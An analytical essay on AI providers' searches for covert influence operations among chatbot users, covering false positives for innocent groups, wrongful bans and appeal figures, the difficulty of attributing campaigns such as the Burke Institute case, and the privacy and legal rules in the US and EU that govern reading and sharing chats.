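The language of a request doesn't narrow the search much. In June 2026, people who mainly used a language other than English made up over half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The most common of these languages were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Someone who asks in Spanish for a polished English post is a typical ChatGPT customer.

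### Whose paperwork looks like an operator's?

Public relations staff are the most obvious innocent people such a search would flag. An agency employee may run several accounts for clients, draft letters for other people to sign, and send a monthly report on how many posts went out and how many people saw them. A political party or charity may similarly ask a chatbot for twenty versions of a message for its supporters to post, then count the results for its head office. In both cases the people named on the posts have agreed to it, but the user may not mention this in the request.

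Civil servants monitor public opinion too. A health ministry's press office might ask for a summary of what people are saying about a vaccine and a plan for answering rumours. The requests about school bullying and traffic enforcement in "Tech and Tariffs", one of the Chinese clusters, could have come from a city official in Shanghai. In an authoritarian state, covert operations are also harder to distinguish from routine government work, because an ordinary official's job may include monitoring critics.

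Translators, disinformation researchers, journalists and police officers may all paste in an operator's own documents. A freelance translator works on whatever clients send and may not know who those clients are. A researcher going through a leak from a Russian troll farm could submit its status reports for weeks. An investigator could check whether the documents appear in a published leak, but a journalist may be working on one that nobody has published yet.

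Exiles may have the most to lose from being wrongly flagged. A Chinese dissident in Berlin might use a VPN because she fears surveillance, post under a false name to protect her parents, and ask about police harassment of people she knows. She and the people who harass her would both use VPNs, write in the same language and raise many of the same subjects. If she pastes in their threats for translation, her chats would also contain some of their text.

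An average error rate understates how often such people would be falsely flagged. Suppose that ten million of the billion users belong to these groups and receive half of the first filter's million false flags. Each would then have a 5% chance of a false flag, about a hundred times the risk for everyone else. A second filter of the same kind would also be most likely to pass these people on to a reviewer.

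Not everyone fits neatly into "hostile" or "innocent". The employees of the think tank in the Dark Clark case apparently didn't know that Russians controlled it. If one of them had used ChatGPT to edit an article, a ban would have hit a real part of the operation and a person who had done nothing wrong. (Investigators can also catch a real operation and name the wrong sponsor, which is a different kind of mistake.)

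### What is known about wrongful bans

Providers sometimes suspend people by mistake. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored access to users it had wrongly suspended, and the incident lasted less than three hours. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which reproduces the company's notice, does not give the number of users affected or the cause.

Google admitted to another mistake in November. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reported that a developer had lost his Google account while trying to use Antigravity, one of the company's AI products. Google said that its systems for stopping account hijackers had caused the suspension and that his use of AI had nothing to do with it. Elon Musk and the head of Epic Games had joined the public argument about the case, and few suspended users get such attention.

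Other cases are known only from the account of the person affected. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs described losing an account after pasting in candidates' CVs. The jobs involved "red-team" work, in which specialists attack a client's systems to test them. If the recruiter's explanation is right, OpenAI flagged routine hiring paperwork as hacking. OpenAI rejected the appeal, and the recruiter suspected that no human had read it.

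The Chinese news site 凤凰网 collected similar complaints in November (*ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃*, 2026). One ChatGPT subscriber wondered whether he had been banned for connecting through VPNs in different regions. OpenAI told another that the account seemed to be linked to one it had closed earlier. The user denied ever having a second account and appealed, but OpenAI upheld the ban about an hour later. In a search for covert operations, a mistaken link like this could put an innocent person in a cluster.

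Some holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). If it was, exiles could be suspended too, because they often still hold the passport of the country they left.

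None of these complaints is known to involve a search for covert operations, but they show how little a suspended user may learn about the accusation. OpenAI states in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it "may notify" users of its reasons. A provider that keeps its signals secret can't fully explain a ban, so an innocent person may have to answer an accusation without knowing its basis.

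People can also lose access to their work when they are banned. Some users in 凤凰网's article said they could no longer open notes and diaries they had kept in ChatGPT. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that Anthropic lets users it has banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, so those banned by mistake need not lose their records.

### What appeals can and can't tell outsiders

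In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the previous six months it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about 3% to almost 11%. This could mean that the company was making more mistakes, getting better at correcting them, or banning different kinds of accounts.

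Anthropic overturned 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or less than 0.4%, but the share that were wrong could be higher because about 96% of the banned accounts produced no appeal. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones, while some innocent users may have given up or never found the form. If the unappealed bans had been wrong as often as Anthropic overturned the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably far too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the published totals can't rule it out. The totals also cover every reason for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't provide an error rate for covert operations.

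OpenAI is less open about this. For the same six months, its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for user data and of child-safety reports, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI must also report on its moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. The explanatory part of its 2024 report, *DSA Transparency Report*, has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but the section contains no error rate for terminated accounts. OpenAI wrote there that human agents typically review the violations that may lead to a termination. It also reported a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test, but that figure doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

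Social media companies' content moderation decisions offer a rough comparison. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million of these decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People tend to appeal when they think they have a good case, so neither figure is an error rate for all decisions. Most of these decisions probably also received much less attention than an investigation of a covert network does. Still, the second figure is a reason for outsiders to check a company's reviews of its own work.

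### Which figures are missing?

No provider appears to have published an error rate for its search for covert operations. The EU may eventually get more information about ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI then had four months to meet additional duties, including assessing risks to fundamental rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. It is unclear whether that assessment will cover OpenAI's searches for covert operations.

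To fill in the worked example with real numbers, outsiders would need to know:

- how many accounts the first search flags, and how many remain after each later stage;
- how often each filter is wrong about innocent accounts, including the ones that an earlier filter has already flagged;
- how these errors vary by language, country and occupation;
- how many accounts the provider bans for covert operations in particular, and how many of those bans it reverses.

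A provider could publish the totals without revealing its signals. It could measure some error rates by asking journalists, translators and public relations staff to volunteer their accounts for testing. Independent reviewers could also reinvestigate a random sample of bans. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such bans were wrong.

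Random samples are much less useful for counting the operators that a search misses. In the first version of the example, the second filter discards 400 operators and about 990,000 innocent accounts, so a reviewer would have to read around 2,500 discarded accounts, on average, to find one operator. Among the accounts that the first filter never flagged, only one in 500,000 is hostile. A more practical test would start with operations that somebody else had exposed, such as another company or a journalist with a leak. The provider could then check how many of the operators had used its chatbot and how many of those it had already caught.

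## How far can the paperwork be believed, and whose is it?

An investigator who has caught a real operation can still misread its paperwork. There are four things to establish about a status report in a chat:

1. Is it genuine, meaning that somebody wrote it for use in the operation?
2. Are its claims true?
3. Who wrote it?
4. Who ordered the work?

Knowing that a report is genuine often doesn't settle whether its claims are true or who was behind it. The Dark Clark operators repeatedly sought help with their reports, and some of the events they described appeared in the press, so the reports were very probably genuine, but some of the claims in them were false. OpenAI found that the writers seemed to be in Russia but never learned who their superior was.

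A provider is better placed than a journalist with a leak to judge whether a document is genuine, because it can see when the user pasted in a draft, what they wanted changed, and what else the account was used for that month. But it can't see what happens to the document after the user copies it out of the chat. A novelist, a police instructor preparing an exercise, or somebody trying to frame a rival could leave a similar record. Inside knowledge, such as the obscure hashtag in the "cyber special operations" reports, makes these explanations less likely but doesn't make it more certain that the user had 300 colleagues.

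A true claim in a report doesn't prove that the report is genuine, since the user may have read about the event in the news, as with the fake obituary of Jie Lijian.

### Why genuine reports contain false claims

Operators have more reason to exaggerate in a genuine report than almost anywhere else, because their pay and standing may depend on the report. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the Dark Clark operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", since the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

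The Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind the Doppelganger campaign of copied newspaper websites, is a better-documented example because so many of its files have leaked. Pamment and Tsurtsumia studied more than 3,000 of them at Lund University and concluded in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the agency had misled the Kremlin about its success, partly by presenting Western alarm as proof that the campaign worked. Analysts who cite the agency's files as evidence of its influence may therefore be citing their own earlier warnings.

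A later planning file shows how easily such an agency can produce impressive numbers. The Khodorkovsky blog published an English translation of the file, *Projects 2026*, with a warning that nobody has verified its figures. One project's target of 540 videos a month for France consists of 90 clips, each adapted for six platforms. Another project's target is 2,000 social media messages a month. Nearly all the targets count what the agency produces, so an operator could meet them without changing anyone's mind.

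Investigators have more reason to trust a report's account of what the staff did than its account of the results. An operator who says he placed an article has to expect his boss to ask for the link. He runs less risk in saying that the article embarrassed a government, because his boss can't easily check what caused the embarrassment.

### What "likely" and "consistent with" mean

Providers rarely state outright who was behind an operation. They use qualifying phrases of varying strength, and it matters which part of the sentence each phrase applies to. The table lists some of OpenAI's phrases.

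| Wording | Operation | Published support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very likely originated in Russia" | Burke Institute accounts | Russian prompts, VPNs, requests to hide signs of Russian authorship | Who employed the users |
| "likely" a private company's social media team | Data Center Bandwagon | Work reports, with the key passages unpublished | The company and its clients |
| Terms "consistent with" China's public security system | Tech and Tariffs | Requests for risk assessments of protests and petitioners | Whether the users were police, contractors or others |
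| "consistent with" Chinese business hours | Sponsored Discontent | Times of activity | Whether the users were in China at all |

"Consistent with" is the weakest of these phrases. It means the evidence is what one would expect if the suspicion were correct, but it may be just as likely if the suspicion is wrong.

"Linked to" can be stronger, but it doesn't specify the kind of link, which might be a payment, a shared email address or an employee's boast. In OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025), for example, some of the Latin American websites connected the supposed author of the articles to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. That connection doesn't establish that the Chinese government was the company's client.

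OpenAI's reports on these operations use the word "likely" without attaching a number to it. American intelligence agencies have a published standard in which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Several claims can each be likely even though it is unlikely that all of them are true. Suppose an analyst is 75% sure that the Data Center Bandwagon users worked for a private company. If they did, the analyst is 75% sure that its clients were provincial governments, and if that is also right, 75% sure that one of those clients ordered the posts about data centres. The probability that all three claims are true is about 42%, which is "unlikely" under the same standard.

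In Tech and Tariffs, the case involving cartoons about American trade policy, OpenAI concluded that the accounts were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. It is easy to read too much into this careful wording, because a police employee, a contractor and an unpaid nationalist could all produce work that suits the party, but only some of them would be following its orders.

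### Admissions, real and staged

Operators sometimes tell the chatbot who employs them. One Sneer Review user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but this has not been verified. The user may have been telling the truth, showing off, or hoping that an official title would make ChatGPT more cooperative.

The user could also have written the paperwork for an investigator to find. Operators can read the providers' reports, so they have reason to expect that somebody may read their chats. A contractor might try to get a competitor blamed, or a Russian team might pretend to be Chinese. Hackers did something similar when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, planting clues in their software that pointed to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. No provider appears to have reported a staged admission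 in a chatbot, though a successful one would not be recognized as staged.

One way to judge an admission is to ask how much work it would take to fake. Anyone can type a sentence about the Propaganda Department. Faking Dark Clark would have meant writing repeated reports about the pay, hiring and dismissal of people who really worked for the think tank, all on the chance that an investigator would read them.

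### Bogus Bylines and the missing client

"Bogus Bylines", the Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed together with Dark Clark, shows that a provider can learn a lot about an operation without finding out who wanted it. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to help write pitches to editors and internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that outlets had published or republished under the seven names. According to Antoniuk, they appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 in roughly a dozen mostly small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers.

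OpenAI didn't name the outlets, but Bot Mutiny relays NPR's finding that they included Middle East Monitor, a British site, and the community section of Daily Kos, an American one. Daily Kos told NPR that the section is separate from its staff's reporting, and according to a disclaimer on the site, staff don't review community posts before publication. An operator who told a client "we are in Daily Kos" would therefore be telling the truth but misleading the client about what the campaign had achieved.

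The articles exist, so the campaign was real. The users mostly wrote their prompts in Persian and appeared to be in Iran. But OpenAI could not identify them or their sponsor, and called the activity only "consistent with" a commercial campaign for hire. The articles' support for Iran's position would fit either a state client or a private one with the same opinions.

Contractors make it harder to tell who ordered the work, because one company may serve several clients and one client may hire several companies. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Israeli network of more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts that was probably working for several distinct clients. The network published partisan material in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran anti-immigrant campaigns in France, Britain and Australia, a mix that would be hard to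 explain if it had only one client.

The same report notes that Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, had outsourced work to the same contractor. Meta had other reasons to connect the two, including earlier findings by the US Department of Justice. On its own, a shared contractor would be weak evidence that the same people were in charge of both, just as two companies can use the same accountant without having the same owner.

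An operator's location can also mislead investigators. Another network promoted Russian interests in France and several African countries. Meta traced it to freelancers in France and Spain and found that they were probably working for individuals in Russia. An investigator who stopped at the freelancers' location would have identified who wrote the material but placed the people giving the orders in the wrong country.

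### The Burke Institute dispute

Organisations that providers accuse of covert influence seldom reply in detail. The International Burke Institute, which gives an address in Tel Aviv, did reply after OpenAI reported in August 2026 that the institute appeared to be the core of a covert Russian operation.

Some of the evidence was on the institute's own website, where OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled had been copied, some of them with mistakes. The site attributed an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. One of the real authors is Kate Hooper, so somebody may have mixed up the two names. Another article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, which suggests a machine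 translation.

That slip doesn't place the author in Russia, because many Israelis speak Russian. The case for a Russian operation depends more on the ChatGPT accounts, whose prompts outsiders cannot see. The users wrote those prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writer was Russian.

The institute denied the accusation in a statement directed at the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which had reported on OpenAI's findings. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* quotes the institute as saying that it "operates in Israel", publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, also quotes the institute as arguing that other people's use of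 its work doesn't in itself prove cooperation or funding.

The argument about other people's use is valid but limited. A group in Russia could promote a foreign think tank simply because it liked its conclusions. But OpenAI found that some of the text its users generated had appeared on accounts bearing the institute's name and logo, including in replies by its Substack account. Unless those accounts were also fake, the users either ran them or supplied text to the people who did. The claim of full attribution is hard to reconcile with the article credited to a food scientist. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the site had changed that byline to Kate Hooper after OpenAI published its report.

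Reporters then contacted people on the institute's list of experts. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with it. *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026) reports that Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, had not known he was listed. Brandt reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never heard of the institute. She also noted that the institute's unsigned statement didn't address UNICEF's denial of a partnership. Two of the listed experts had died before the institute was founded.

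These checks are valuable because they don't depend on OpenAI's records. They show that the institute misrepresented its connections, but a fraudster seeking prestige might do the same without any government's help.

The best outside support for the Russian connection comes from Meta, which linked the institute's Facebook and Instagram network to people in Russia. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta investigated after OpenAI shared information with it, so it may have started out expecting to find Russians, but it had records of the accounts and payments that OpenAI didn't have.

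There may also be a connection to the Social Design Agency, whose leaked planning file includes a fake think tank with an English website, to be followed by German, French and Spanish versions. Each site was to publish 50 reworked or summarised reports from respected think tanks a month. The plan resembles the Burke Institute, but the file doesn't name it, and Dark Clark's operators also had a think tank. The resemblance is a good reason to look for payments or shared staff, but it is only weak evidence of a connection.

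OpenAI found online traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine their relationship with the users in Russia. They could be partners, employees or people the operators deceived. So the website's deception is well established and the Russian connection is probable, but nobody has publicly shown who ordered the work.

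### Hamilton 68: a secret list of "Russian" accounts

Hamilton 68, an older case, shows what can go wrong when outsiders have to take an attribution on trust. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group at the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched the website in August 2017 to display the topics that about 600 Twitter accounts were discussing. The group described the accounts as linked to Russian influence efforts but kept the list secret. News organisations used the site for many stories about Russian bots promoting American hashtags.

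Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on the list by examining the site's requests for Twitter data. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails in which Yoel Roth, a Twitter executive, objected that most of the accounts were neither Russian nor automated. Many belonged to real people, often American conservatives, and only a few dozen had originated in Russia. An account's apparent origin proves little by itself, since a competent Russian operator would hide the real one, but Twitter could see much more about these accounts than the site's creators could.

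The Alliance replied that it had never claimed all the accounts were under Russian control. It had openly included people who spread Russian themes of their own accord, and it blamed journalists for oversimplifying. This defence has some merit, but the same label covered both paid operators in St Petersburg and Americans who happened to agree with them, and without the list readers couldn't tell how many of each there were. Twitter could have corrected the stories, but it didn't publish its analysis at the time.

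OpenAI usually has better evidence than Hamilton 68 had. It can see a user ask for comments written in the voice of an American, while Hamilton 68 had to infer influence from accounts' public behaviour. But Twitter could reconstruct Hamilton 68's secret list of accounts, and no outside company can reconstruct a set of ChatGPT conversations.

### OpenAI's stake in its own findings

OpenAI's own interests were at stake in both Chinese campaigns it exposed in June 2026, because it depends on data centres and was the target of claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. An American who opposes a data centre near her home could reasonably worry that people would now dismiss her arguments as Chinese propaganda.

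OpenAI anticipated part of this objection. It called the American debate legitimate and wrote that the operators had tried to exploit existing concerns. It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity, and rated the Tech and Tariffs campaign 1, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale. PC Gamer described the campaign's results as "basically nothing" in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*.

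OpenAI reported that hardly anyone saw the posts, which a company trying to blame China for opposition to data centres would have little reason to do. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI exaggerated the threat, but a weaker answer to the charge that it published selectively. OpenAI devoted a separate report to two campaigns with almost no audience, and explained that they mattered for what they revealed about the operators' intentions. Perhaps it would have done the same for a covert campaign in favour of data centres, but outsiders can't check that without knowing which cases it left out.

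OpenAI also cited a precedent, documented by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant. In 2022 a Chinese network attacked Lynas, an Australian mining company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, and later two North American competitors of China's rare earth industry. This precedent makes it more plausible that Chinese operators would target an American AI company, but it can't show who ran the accounts in 2026.

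The report is least convincing on the supposed data leak. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false", but it was judging an accusation against itself. Its case for connecting the accounts to the other campaign relied on their behaviour on X. Outsiders could normally check that behaviour, but X seems to have suspended the accounts.

The report also mixes its findings with a political argument. It describes data centres as part of a foundation for American leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". A reader can accept that the accounts were deceptive without accepting the political argument.

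### What outside checking would require

Reporters could test the Burke Institute's claims because it had a public website and a list of people to call. They could do much less with a work report that existed only in a chat and on a superior's computer. To check a finding of that kind, outsiders would need several things:

- **Names and copies of the social media accounts involved**, saved before the platforms remove them. Meta already publishes technical details of the networks it removes on GitHub, so that researchers can look for related activity.
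- **The passages that support the attribution**, with private details removed and a separate level of confidence for each step. For Data Center Bandwagon, these would include the passages pointing to provincial clients.
- **Access to the fuller record for a few vetted reviewers**, who should write down their own attribution before reading the company's. They would also need to see the evidence against it and the competing explanations that investigators considered.
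- **A list of the operations that the provider found but didn't publish**, even if only the reviewers can see it, so that they can look for bias in the selection.

Access to the underlying material would help resolve small discrepancies. For example, OpenAI dated the Burke Institute articles in its sample from September 2025 onwards, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing on archived copies of the site from before October. The institute may have backdated some articles, or the archive might have missed them. Someone with the list of 36 articles and OpenAI's saved copies could probably find out which.

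Twitter set a precedent for releasing data on this scale in October 2018, when it published more than ten million tweets from accounts it had connected to the Internet Research Agency and to Iran. Researchers could draw their own conclusions from them. But those tweets had already been public. Chats can contain victims' names, colleagues' messages and private details about people the provider has wrongly accused, so a provider couldn't simply post them online.

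Other providers can check some of a company's findings. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection. A competitor has its own records and no obvious reason to protect OpenAI's conclusions, but its investigators may share some of OpenAI's assumptions about Russia and China.

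Even with access to every chat, reviewers could not fully attribute some operations. If the Bogus Bylines operators never mentioned their client to ChatGPT, identifying the client would take a bank record, a leak or somebody willing to talk.

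## What may a provider read, keep and pass on?

A provider has to examine a great many innocent status reports to find an operator's. A filter for dangerous requests also checks innocent conversations, but it intrudes less. A program that looks for nerve agent recipes can check each message separately, discard it at once, and send human reviewers only the few that look dangerous. A search for covert operations has to keep chats for weeks, because a translated shift plan means little until an investigator can see it beside the same user's other requests. It also has to compare different people's accounts, and much of what it sends to reviewers will be legitimate office work. In the earlier worked example, reviewers would open about 10,000 innocent accounts.

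Office work also involves a lot of other people's private information. A manager who wants help with a performance review may paste in details of a colleague's sick leave, and a lawyer may paste in a client's plans. The colleague and the client never agreed to the provider's terms and will probably never learn that a stranger read about them.

### What the written policies allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve a broad right to look for abuse in consumer chats. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists preventing misuse among the company's purposes, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains what happens to a chat after an automated system flags it.

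The companies differ more in what they keep. The table covers consumer accounts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | 24 August 2026 | Undated | 13 October 2026, with notes of 26 October |
| Chats the user deletes | Removes them within 30 days, with exceptions | Removes them within 30 days, with exceptions | Deletes them unless a person has reviewed them |
| Flagged, banned or reviewed chats | May keep them after a ban, with no stated limit | Keeps them for up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores for up to 7 | Keeps reviewed chats for up to 3 years |

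A mistaken flag can therefore reduce a user's privacy even if it never leads to a ban. Anthropic's two-year period depends on an automated flag, so it can apply before any person has judged the chat. Anthropic may also use flagged chats to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy, and this rule appears in both.

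If a user turns off Google's "Keep activity" setting, Google stores their new chats for 72 hours. An investigator with only 72 hours of chats would not see two monthly reports from the same user. But Google may still have people review these chats to protect its users and the public, and it keeps some data for longer to prevent fraud and abuse.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) gives the fullest description of human review. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access and binds them to confidentiality. The description is mainly about violence, so it is unclear how closely investigators of covert operations follow the same procedure.

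### Business customers who keep their own records

Some business customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. This makes it very hard for the provider to spot a pattern that takes a month to appear. The agreements don't cover all data, though. For example, Anthropic keeps documents uploaded through one of its file services until the customer deletes them.

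In June 2026, Anthropic tried to close this gap by requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention on its other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. Customers objected, particularly banks, hospitals and law firms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft was among the companies that restricted their staff's use of the models.

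In August OpenAI previewed a different solution, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer's chats stay on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns what type of activity it is and how serious, but its staff can't read the chats. The customer can choose to share them to appeal.

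Anthropic announced a similar system soon afterwards. The customer can store the monitoring data, and warnings go to the customer's own security team, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the newest generally available models with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (as of November 2026). Every other business customer still has a minimum retention period of 30 days on those models.

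These systems suit a bank worried about a stolen password. They would work less well against a marketing company that runs fake accounts for a government, because Anthropic would send its warning to the company itself. OpenAI could ban such a company based on the automated signal, but its investigators could not read the work reports, look for an innocent explanation, or publish what the company had done. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as examples of what its system looks for, but not influence operations.

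The arrangement also favours customers with bargaining power. More than 100 companies helped Anthropic design its system. A freelance translator on a consumer plan, who may handle equally confidential documents, can't ask for the same terms.

### When a provider tells the police

The policies give providers wide discretion to pass chats on. OpenAI may share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or others if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that somebody has broken its terms or the law. It says it will comply with the law when doing so. Exchanges with industry peers such as Meta have helped investigators find scam centres.

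Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026 requires a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm, dealing with illegal activity or enforcing the company's terms. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as added clarity about sharing data with third parties. This description is roughly fair, since the January version already let the company assist government investigations, but the new text is more explicit about sharing data to enforce Anthropic's own rules. Google's notice for Gemini mentions legally enforceable government requests and otherwise relies on the company's general privacy policy.

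In practice, OpenAI has described a narrower rule, under which it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. That rule came under pressure after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent conversations, and that employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The company had decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold.

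After the Canadian government demanded an explanation, OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police. In April it wrote that the criteria now allow for a user who never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI had found the account, so the dispute was about what it should have done next. A lower threshold might prevent a killing, but it will also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting.

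Most administrative use falls far below this threshold, because a plan for fake Facebook accounts doesn't threaten anyone's life. The "cyber special operations" reports are a harder case, since the user described intimidating dissidents and their relatives. But the user had ties to Chinese law enforcement, so the usual referral to local police might alert the user's colleagues. The provider would instead have to approach the authorities where the victims live, or the victims themselves.

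### The American rules

The main US statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from voluntarily disclosing their contents. It makes exceptions for the user's consent, for protecting the company's own rights and property, and for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company may also give the police evidence of a crime that it obtained "inadvertently". That exception is hard to apply to a search designed to find operators, so a provider would probably have to rely on one of the others.

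Congress wrote the act with email and rented computers in mind, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to chatbots. One part of the act protects stored material only if the company has no right to look at it for purposes beyond storage and processing. If a provider reserves the right to train its models on chats, that part may not cover those chats, which would leave users with less protection than they expect.

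The police can also demand data. Anthropic explains in its report on government requests that a search warrant can cover a user's prompts and the model's answers, while a subpoena or certain court orders can cover details such as a name and email address.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, so it does not stop a company from searching its own servers unless the company is acting as the government's agent. To decide this, courts usually ask whether officials knew of the search and encouraged or accepted it, and whether the company was pursuing its own purposes or trying to help the police. A provider that looks for fake accounts to protect its service is acting privately. If an intelligence agency gave it a list of topics and asked for the names of everyone who wrote about them, a court could well decide that the government was doing the searching.

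Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision about a package that delivery workers had opened, officials can repeat a private search without a warrant but can't go beyond it. Appeals courts disagree about what this means for automated searches. In 2021 one of them held that a police officer had violated the Fourth Amendment by opening a man's email attachments without a warrant. Google's software had matched the attachments to known images of child abuse, but no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have allowed such searches. The same question would arise if an AI agent flagged a work report and the provider forwarded it unread. Where the stricter reading applies, the police may be able to read more without a warrant if the provider's staff have already read more.

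Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that break their privacy promises. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the commission was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about their privacy policies, safeguards and safety incidents. Nothing made public so far connects the inquiry to searches for covert operations. But if a company promised that only a few reviewers could open flagged chats and then let many more employees do so, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive.

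The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to foreigners outside the United States. A Chinese exile in Berlin who uses an American chatbot therefore depends mostly on European law.

### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. For monitoring abuse, both OpenAI and Google rely largely on "legitimate interests". A company that does so has to pass three tests:

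1. It has a lawful and genuine interest, such as keeping fraudsters off its service.
2. It needs to use the data for that purpose and could not manage with something less intrusive.
3. Its interest is not overridden by the interests and rights of the people concerned.

The second and third tests are the difficult ones here. A provider that follows a tip about 20 accounts can explain why it needs to read them. Keeping and comparing every user's office work in case some of it belongs to an operator is harder to justify. Users can also object to processing on this basis, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

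European law gives special protection to data that reveals someone's politics, religion, health or ethnic origin. A legitimate interest is not enough to justify using such data, and the company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. A search for covert political campaigns will almost inevitably pick up real people's political opinions. An agent can't tell whether a political post is deceptive without processing it, even if the provider is looking for deception rather than opinions, as OpenAI's investigators insist they are.

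In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta, as a commercial company, could not in principle claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with the police. A provider has a stronger legal case if it searches to protect its own service and refers cases to the police only as a result of those searches.

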